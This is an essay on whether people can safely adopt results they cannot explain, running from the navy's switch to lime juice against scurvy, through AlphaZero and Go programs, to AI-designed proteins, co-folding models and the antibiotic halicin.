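Trotter thought it strange that the acid should keep its power after being boiled, combined with lime and then driven out by another acid, and he wrote that "here all conjecture must stop." If he had known about an ingredient that heat destroys, he would have had good reason to doubt his result.

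The serious mistake came later, in the 1860s, when the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. According to BlueSci's *forgotten knowledge*, people assumed limes would work better because they thought limes were more acidic. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and the suppliers' juice had often touched air or copper pipes, which destroyed some of the vitamin.

Two Arctic voyages show the effect of switching from lemon to lime juice. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed remarkably free of scurvy for two hard years. The crews of the *Alert* and the *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly from it by the end of their first Arctic winter. The voyages differed in other ways, but the result fits what chemists later found in the fruit.

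Few sailors still depended on the juice, so few people noticed that it had stopped working. On a bad diet, scurvy takes roughly four to eight months to produce clear symptoms. By the 1870s steamships had shortened most voyages, and crews ate fresh food in port before they could fall ill. On a six-week crossing, almost any daily drink would have seemed to prevent scurvy. Only polar explorers still went without fresh food long enough to test the ration, and they were a tiny share of the people who drank it.

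When the failures became known, many doctors doubted that fruit prevented scurvy at all. An editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), asked whether the juice that the navy had issued for a century was "a mere fetich." It discussed the theory of the polar explorer Frederick Jackson and the physician Vaughan Harley that scurvy was a slow poisoning by tainted food. They had good evidence that something was wrong with the accepted view. The explorers Nansen and Johansen had wintered in the Arctic on nothing but fresh walrus and bear meat without getting scurvy.

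Jackson and Harley had also fed monkeys tinned meat. Monkeys that got meat from freshly opened tins stayed well, while those that got meat from tins left open for some days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group got the stale meat plus an apple or a banana every day, and fell ill too, though less severely. Apples and bananas contain little vitamin C compared with lemons, but nobody at the time could have known which fruits to test, so the result seemed to show that fruit did not prevent scurvy. The editorial did not call the question settled, and it also credited shorter voyages and better food with much of the decline in scurvy.

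Doctors in 1900 were in some ways further from the answer to scurvy than the navy had been in 1795. Guly (2011), in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*, finds that there was great confusion about its cause when explorers set out for the Antarctic. Some experts blamed a lack of fruit and vegetables, and others blamed poison in tinned food, or dirt and damp. The bacteriologist Almroth Wright thought that scurvy came from too much acid in the blood, which would mean that an acidic cure was harmful.

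Researchers resolved this confusion with a better test, some time before they had the full explanation. In Norway in 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which cannot make their own vitamin C. Scientists could then compare foods in weeks, and by 1918 a group in London had shown that fresh lime juice protected animals only about a quarter as well as fresh lemon juice. Guly reports that most experts accepted the vitamin explanation by about 1920, but some did not until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932. *Vitamin C fortification* credits Albert Szent-Györgyi with extracting the vitamin as sugar-like crystals, W. N. Haworth with working out its structure, and King and Waugh with obtaining it from lemon juice.

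The explanation came 137 years after the navy adopted lemon juice. It showed why the fresh bear meat, which contains a little vitamin C, had worked and why the concentrate had failed. It also allowed chemists to measure the vitamin in any batch of juice, and soon to make the vitamin without fruit.

The navy's switch from lemons to limes is the best historical case for the argument about unexplained results. Because nobody knew what the active ingredient was, nobody could tell whether a change of fruit, pipe or pan had removed it. The juice's long record of success discouraged anyone from testing it again, and when it failed, people couldn't tell whether the batch was bad or the remedy itself didn't work. But the navy could have avoided most of the harm without knowing any chemistry, by comparing limes with lemons on long voyages before it switched. Its belief about acidity also did harm that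 ignorance alone would not have done, since an official with no theory would have had no reason to think limes were better.

### Can people improve something without understanding it?

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that reproduces some of this on a small scale. They gave students in Lille, France, a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each, and asked them to arrange the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 (12^4) possible arrangements. Only two things affected the speed. A wheel spins up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its center of mass begins high and slightly forward.

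Each student had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Students earned more if they and their successor did well. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap.

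After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of new wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster, in effect checking a new claim each time. The first students averaged 4.60 out of 10 and the fifth 4.47, so the later students were no better at checking, even though they had inherited much better wheels.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next student. Speeds rose about as much as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both the weights' distance from the axle and the center of mass. Another 32 got a theory about one of these, and 18 got an irrelevant one.

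Students who inherited half a theory mostly built the kind of wheel it implied was better. They did better than students without a theory on test questions about that half, but worse on questions about the other half. Some students without a theory happened to build only one kind of wheel and had the same uneven knowledge, so the narrow search was probably the cause. The groups were small and Derex's team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the result on speed. Still, the pattern closely resembles what happened when people decided that lemons worked because they were acidic.

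Other researchers dispute the flat test scores. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that François Osiurak's group in Lyon noticed that every question offered "no difference" as a third answer, although it was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to be right about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon group built its own wheel, wrote new tests without that option, and found that people's understanding improved along with the wheel.

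Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test had no clear relation to theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because people practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

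That is a fair criticism of an experiment about how human technology evolved. But people who check an AI system's claims have to judge things they did not build, so it would matter a lot if practice at building does not prepare people to judge such things.

The wheels got faster in all three experiments, but the results differ on how far understanding lagged behind. The experiments also made improvement easy, because each run took about half a minute and gave a single number, whereas a ship's surgeon had to wait months for a much less certain answer.

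Traditional ways of preparing cassava show that people can also manage without an explanation when feedback is very slow, as long as conditions change little. Cassava is a root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, and its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people grate the root, wash it, drain it, and let it stand for days before baking it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of this practice, in which people clearly don't know the reasons for several of the steps. They follow the steps because their elders did. This is wise because the harm from low doses of cyanide can take years to appear, so a cook who skipped a step would at first notice only that the work was easier.

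Copying a technique this way works while conditions stay the same. The same paper argues that people who need to adapt a technique to new conditions will often have to know why it worked. In the 1980s, for example, some families in what was then Zaire began selling much of their cassava to the cities and shortened the soaking to keep up with demand. This was followed by cases of konzo, a disease that permanently weakens or paralyzes the legs. Once researchers knew that cyanide was the danger, they could measure it in flour and devise a safe shortcut, which is to wet the flour, spread it thinly and let the cyanide gas escape for a few hours.

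### What is different about results that AI finds?

In nearly all these cases, much of the checking happened through long use. Doctors had used aspirin for more than eighty years before they found the link with Reye's syndrome, and anesthetics for more than a century before Denborough and Lovell described malignant hyperthermia. A field that adopts new results quickly doesn't have decades of experience with each one.

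Adopting more results makes this worse. Suppose a hidden fault usually takes ten years to show up. A field that adopts five unexplained results a year will have adopted 50 more by the time it learns what was wrong with the first, and a field that adopts 500 a year will have adopted 5,000. The problem grows even if the new results are as reliable as the old ones. To keep the number at 50, the second field would have to find faults in about five weeks.

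Checking can be faster in some fields. Using guinea pigs, Holst and Frölich could compare two fruits in a few weeks instead of over a long voyage, and researchers today have far better tools. Explanations can come faster too. Scientists needed 78 years to identify the enzyme that aspirin blocks, but the team behind the AI-designed antibiotic NG1 had a likely target by the time it published the drug. Some harms, however, take years to develop in a person, as with cassava, and no tool can fully remove that wait. The speed of adoption matters most for results that may cause such harms, including many medicines and materials.

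Carter also emphasizes that metformin came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials, and that people chose the questions at every stage. Carter worries that AI systems may instead produce findings in concepts that don't match ours, so that people can't interpret or use them.

In 1949, nobody understood why lithium worked, and Cade's own reasoning was wrong. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people stopped doing a task themselves, understanding usually passed to someone else. Lithium, ether and lemon juice are a problem for this reply because nobody understood their mechanisms in the first place.

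When nobody could explain why an earlier method worked, people generally still knew how it had been found. Cade could tell other doctors why he had picked lithium, what else he had tried and how his patients had fared. Somebody could usually give a similar account of any result a field adopted, apart from a few cases such as the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. A laboratory can now log every compound its AI system rejected, and the log may be far more complete than Cade's notes. But it helps only if somebody reads it, and it may list the choices without the reasons for them.

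Even a wrong reason can help someone check a decision. Anyone who asked in the 1870s why the navy had switched to limes could have learned that people thought acidity cured scurvy, and then looked up Lind's trial, in which two sailors drank vinegar and stayed ill. If an AI system recommended a similar switch today and nobody could say why, a skeptic would have no such assumption to check and would have to start by testing the fruit.

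## Can experts learn what chess and Go programs know?

A chess player can test a surprising move in minutes by playing on from it against a strong program, whereas the Royal Navy would have needed months at sea to compare limes with lemons. The rules stay the same, and the Elo rating system turns results into a single number for the strength of any player, human or machine. Centuries of recorded games also help show whether a program's idea is new. If experts can't learn from unexplained results in chess and Go, they probably can't do it anywhere.

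Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, report that AlphaGo Zero won 89 to 11 against the version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie. After his defeat, Ke Jie concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go."

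AlphaZero applies the same method to chess. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to explore promising continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero starts with a random network and plays against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. AlphaZero neither receives nor produces explanations of why a move is good.

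AlphaZero nevertheless learns some concepts that people already know. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it had never been trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

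### How do researchers find a concept they have no name for?

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. One late layer, for example, turns each chess position into 16,384 numbers. A direction in that layer is a list of 16,384 weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

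To find candidates, the team picked positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move, since ideas that AlphaZero learned late are more likely to be complex. In each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected, and solved this problem:

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activity *t* steps into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same depth in a rejected one. The concept has to score at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the team reversed the inequality. The L1 norm, ‖*v*‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimizing it pushes most weights to zero, which leaves a sparse direction that depends on relatively few of the 16,384 numbers. Setting every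 weight to zero would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require some gap between the two scores.

The team filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished one about positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games with as many from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original set.

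The novelty filter does not show that an idea is new to grandmasters, who might know it well but seldom reach positions that call for it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, and say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero applies it to particular arrangements of pieces.

### Why did AlphaZero retreat its queen?

The team turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first rank (Qc1).

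The retreat makes sense because the attack cannot break through. AlphaZero regroups on the other side of the board, where the queen can go to c4 and a bishop to a4, and Black's pawn on c6 becomes a target. The plan is slow, so Black has time to respond. In AlphaZero's main line, the bishop takes the pawn six moves later and Black's queen recaptures. White's knight then retreats, attacking a Black rook and opening the file for White's rook to attack the queen.

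In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report that the grandmaster who tried this puzzle chose Rxh5 and thought it was the only move that kept the game level. AlphaZero evaluated Qc1 as the only move that kept an advantage.

A strong player who has seen the line can fairly easily check why Qc1 works, but the concept behind the move is much harder to define. Schut and colleagues describe it as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board," and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Experts can therefore understand each solution without being able to say what the puzzles have in common.

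### What did the grandmasters learn?

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or close to that level. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they solved puzzles without help. In phase 2 they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and in phase 3 they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and AlphaZero, unlike a conversational model, could not answer questions, so they had only the examples to learn from.

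| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Since scores changed by whole puzzles, with eight rises and two falls, an ordinary standard error across the concepts would be at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but by a much smaller margin.

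The study had no human control group, such as grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, or after seeing its answers to unrelated positions. The team made the second comparison only for the network it taught. So the players may have improved partly because they realized that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for unobvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but four players are too few to settle the question, and the team calls the result a proof of concept.

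*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt, that a grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's move in one puzzle may have overlooked a later queen sacrifice, not the concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, while AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a weakening pawn move and then retreated it to e3. Strong players have long known this trick, but here it makes the queen sacrifice possible several moves later. No set of examples can give a person AlphaZero's capacity for calculation. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, since in phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

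Applying an idea to a new position is a good test of understanding in Hills's sense, the ability to draw conclusions in a new case. But the scoring counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, so it can't show whether the players got better at noticing when AlphaZero is wrong. A grandmaster's comment on a drawn endgame comes closer to showing this. AlphaZero pushed a pawn that forced the draw at once, and the grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move." Other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. The grandmaster could see that AlphaZero's training, which assumes an equally strong opponent, doesn't account for that chance.

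### Do stronger networks move away from human concepts?

Teaching of this kind would be harder if networks used fewer human concepts in their deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found this pattern in a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without search, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025). They tried to tell from the network's internal activity whether a position showed one of six human concepts, such as control of the center. In early layers they were right up to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, they were typically right 50 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

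The researchers also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. A method fitted to ordinary chess for reading the network's concepts did 4 to 11 percentage points worse, depending on the concept, and the network itself played much worse. The network's concepts seem to depend partly on familiar positions, whereas a person who understands why the center matters can still use the idea on a shuffled board.

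The drift may not happen in chess networks generally. Schut and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaZero in 2023, using strategic concepts from the same collection of positions, and their method was right about 90 percent of the time even in late layers. A low score can also mean that the network stores a concept in a form the method can't read. Together, the two results suggest that a network's design and training affect how closely its concepts resemble ours, so people would have to check each network.

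### What happened to human Go after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

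The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before 2016, a move that departed from known sequences was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, measured by the chance of winning. Afterward the difference was about 0.1 percentage points.

Players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. By move 21, 99 percent of games no longer followed any recorded sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better. The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe a natural experiment in *Computers and chess masters*. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not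 improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

One weakness is that KataGo acted as the judge. A player who has absorbed KataGo's preferences will score well even where KataGo is mistaken.

The programs did not overturn human opening play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between people since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. The openings of programs that had learned without human games largely matched those people already used, so Ke Jie was too pessimistic, at least about the first few moves.

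### How did an amateur's trick beat superhuman programs?

Learning from Go programs did not reveal one of their worst weaknesses. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It found what they call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million possibilities per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

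In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. One, already made by KataGo's developer, was to add examples of the attack to its training. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 percent of its games against a slightly older network at a lower search setting.

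The team then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The final network beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate search setting. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and the ring attack still worked. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn what it gets wrong.

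People see the different rings as much the same problem. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognize and defend them, whereas the retrained networks kept failing on new versions. This is some of the best evidence from games that human understanding is worth keeping as a check. People who know why a ring of stones can die don't need a new example for each shape. But their understanding did not expose the weakness by itself. A program searching for failures found it, after KataGo's victories over strong players had not revealed it.

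### How much of this carries over to science?

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on learning from machines. It had the kind of control group that the grandmaster study lacked, but used a far easier task. The 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. Participants who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. Those who accepted three early losses could reach the largest rewards and earn up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50).

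The team formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players, and let each generation learn from the one before. In 15 groups, three trained machines took part in the first generation. Among the 600 people in the all-human groups, only one discovered the better strategy. In the other 15 groups, people learned it from the machines, and nine of those groups kept it through every later generation. Between 30 and 50 percent of those players could describe it in writing.

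Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people keep a machine's discovery if it is hard to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better. Their participants could see each demonstrator's average score, and most chose the demonstrator with the highest. Scientists rarely have such a clear score. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a superhuman system whose discoveries have not yet become human intuitions.

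Practice material is also much harder to produce in science. AlphaZero can supply as many puzzles as a teacher wants, with answers, while the team behind the antibiotic NG1 had to make and test each variant in the laboratory. The grandmasters also already had a rich vocabulary for chess, whereas Schut and colleagues think that people in other fields may need new language before they can learn what a machine has found.

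Some of these methods should transfer to other fields. Researchers can test whether a concept helps a second network before they spend an expert's time on it, at least in fields where they can check the second network's answers. They can also train one system to look for another's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did. In Go, the final score shows whether the attack worked, but if an attacker finds a molecule that a drug-prediction model seems to misjudge, chemists have to make and test the molecule to learn whether the attacker or the model is wrong.

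## How much is understood about AI-designed proteins and AI-found drugs?

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can measure a shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this sometimes takes years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a blind contest by predicting shapes from amino acid sequences, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures, and biologists use them routinely.

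AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but it does not show how the chain folds into that shape. It compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many clues like this into coordinates for the atoms and gives each part of the chain a confidence score. A real chain folds without these clues, often in under a second, because its atoms attract and repel one another and the water around them.

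Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has learned some of that physics anyway. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes without the related sequences, and its confidence scores separated the good candidates from the bad ones very well. They concluded that it had learned a rough rule for how stable a shape is. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite studies that suggest otherwise, including one that found AlphaFold relies on memorized structures when it predicts proteins that can switch between two shapes.

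For many purposes, the lack of an explanation for how proteins fold doesn't matter. A chemist looking for a drug needs to know a protein's shape, but not how it folded. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* that searches based on AlphaFold 2's structures have found new drug-like molecules about as often as searches based on measured structures. AlphaFold is much less useful to researchers studying diseases in which proteins misfold, because they need to know how the chain folds. Researchers can still check a predicted shape by measuring the protein's structure, even if they don't know how the network made the prediction.

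### Designing new proteins

Protein designers work in the other direction. They decide what a protein should do, usually bind to a particular target, and look for an amino acid chain that will do it. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023, is a diffusion model, a type of network also used to generate images. It was trained to remove random noise, a little at a time, that had been added to known protein structures. To design a new protein, the laboratory starts with pure noise next to a chosen patch of the target, and RFdiffusion turns the noise step by step into a plausible backbone. A second network proposes amino acids for that backbone, and AlphaFold predicts whether the chain will fold and bind as intended. The designers then make and test the most promising proteins.

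About 19 percent of the RFdiffusion designs that Baker's laboratory tested bound to their targets, whereas earlier methods often needed thousands of attempts to find one that worked. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports a much higher success rate, though per target rather than per design, with Anthropic's Claude models designing working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude ran existing open-source design models, and Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the computing budget at up to $10,000 per target.

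The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a success rate per design and the other is per target. If each design had a 19 percent chance of working, independently of the others, 20 designs would include at least one success 98.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.81^20). Real targets differ a lot in difficulty, so the true chance would be lower, but a method can still succeed on a high share of targets when many of its designs fail.

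A designed binder is in one way better understood than most drugs, because its designers chose which part of the target it should bind. They have an explanation before they make it, and they can check it by measuring the structure of the two proteins bound together. But about four in five of the RFdiffusion designs failed after passing the computer checks. If people fully understood why the successful ones bind, they could have predicted most of those failures. The networks that design and check the proteins also learned mostly from the same public archive of structures, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement can't replace the laboratory test.

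With AI, researchers can almost immediately get a basic explanation of how these proteins bind. The proteins' limits are harder to establish, because testing whether a protein binds its target doesn't show what else it binds in the body or whether the immune system will attack it.

### Have binding models learned physics?

Most drugs are much smaller than proteins and work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, called the binding site. Chemists call a molecule that fits there a ligand. Newer models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the protein and ligand together, which is called co-folding. In one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 angstroms (0.2 nanometers) of their measured positions, compared with 38 percent for DiffDock, the best earlier system.

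Masters and colleagues, at the University of Basel, wanted to know whether such models had learned why ligands bind. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negatively charged tail, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and asked four models where ATP would go. They did this in three ways:

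- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the charges that hold ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

With glycine, all four models still put ATP in its usual place. With phenylalanine, some of them moved it, but two left it entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that was not in the data. Three models again kept the ligand in almost the same position, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein.

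The team then altered 285 protein-ligand pairs and gave them to AlphaFold 3. It put more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly in the same positions as before. Its confidence score was little help in spotting these cases, since 42 to 52 percent of the ligands kept their original positions even among the high-confidence predictions.

Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics simulations, which estimate how often a ligand stays in the pocket. ATP was bound 61 percent of the time in normal CDK2 and never in the phenylalanine version or the one with dissimilar amino acids. In the glycine version, ATP was bound 42 percent of the time because it could bind to the protein's backbone. The glycine test is therefore fairly weak evidence against the models, and the other two tests are much stronger evidence.

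In a second experiment, the team attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that hold it in the protein's pocket. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, and the researchers treat this as the expected response. But in their own simulations, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group and 6 percent with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early.

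The failures probably occur because most of these models look up related sequences and known structures before they make a prediction. Changing 11 of CDK2's 298 amino acids hardly affects what that search finds, so the model gets almost the same information as before. These failures could matter for patients, because tumors and microbes often become resistant to a drug through changes in the site where it binds. In some people with leukemia, a single changed amino acid stops the drug imatinib from fitting. A model that doesn't account for such changes could predict that a drug still binds when it doesn't.

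### Why the test needed a theory

An automated search would probably have missed this failure. Earlier researchers had attacked AlphaFold 2 by having a computer look for small changes to a protein that caused a large change in the prediction. That method needs no theory of binding, because such a large change is suspicious in itself. The co-folding models' predictions instead stayed the same when they should have changed, which people can recognize as a mistake only if they have a reason to expect a change.

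The Basel team had such a reason. They knew that opposite charges attract and that two atoms can't occupy the same space. In principle, a laboratory could have found the failure without any theory, by making altered proteins and measuring whether ATP stuck to them. But 11 positions with 20 possible amino acids each give about 200 trillion versions of the pocket (20^11), and the researchers used theory to choose which few to try. They also used it to work out what the result should be, so they didn't have to make the proteins.

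This is good evidence that people check new claims partly by knowing why older results hold. An AI system trained on the chemistry literature could probably propose the same test today, but somebody would still have to judge whether its expected answer was right.

Kim and colleagues gave the newer models a more favorable test, using questions that drug developers ask. They had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They compared three co-folding models with DOCK3.7, an older program that uses approximate physics to score how well a ligand fits. They also tested whether the programs could tell molecules that bind from those that don't, using molecules from three earlier drug searches. The last three columns give the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so 50 percent is no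 better than guessing.

| Program | Mac1 ligands placed correctly | Sigma-2 receptor | AmpC enzyme | Dopamine D4 receptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 70% | 56% | 61% | 46% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% | 84% | 68% | 71% |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% | 79% | 77% | 71% |

AlphaFold 3 was the best of these at placing ligands that do bind, but the worst at distinguishing ligands that bind from those that don't. The comparison somewhat favors DOCK3.7, because docking was used to choose the molecules for those three searches.

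AlphaFold 3 also got many ligand positions right while getting the pocket wrong. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 angstroms, and AlphaFold 3 never predicted this. Kim and colleagues see this as further evidence that co-folding models learn patterns of interaction more than physics. Even so, the models' accuracy on Mac1 did not depend much on whether a ligand resembled those in the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depended strongly on this resemblance across many proteins. The results may be compatible, because public databases already held up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands, so the pocket was familiar even when the ligand was new.

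The physics-based program, DOCK3.7, placed fewer ligands correctly, but its failures overlapped less with those of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, which tended to fail on the same molecules. A chemist who wants to check an AlphaFold 3 prediction would therefore do better to use DOCK3.7 than another co-folding model.

### Halicin and abaucin

In February 2020, Jonathan Stokes, a biologist then at MIT, and his colleagues reported halicin, the first well-known antibiotic that a neural network picked out. They had tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a network to predict which ones stopped it from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 molecules that researchers had already studied for other diseases. The team tested the top 99, and 51 of them worked. Halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, stood out because its structure was unlike those of known antibiotics.

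The network's prediction did not explain how halicin killed bacteria. Researchers often investigate this by growing bacteria with a drug until some become resistant, then checking which genes have changed. This failed with halicin because *E. coli* developed no resistance in 30 days. The team instead measured which genes became more or less active, and the changes suggested that halicin affected the bacterium's membrane. Bacteria pump protons out across the membrane and use the flow back in to power the cell. Halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that helps drive this flow.

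The paper that announced halicin also gave a mechanism for it, although chemists still can't fully explain how the molecule carries it out. Using AI neither delayed the discovery of the mechanism nor helped with it. The network's choice of halicin is still unexplained, but that has little bearing on whether the drug would be safe. Halicin's limits in people are a larger unknown, since the published evidence of treatment comes from mice.

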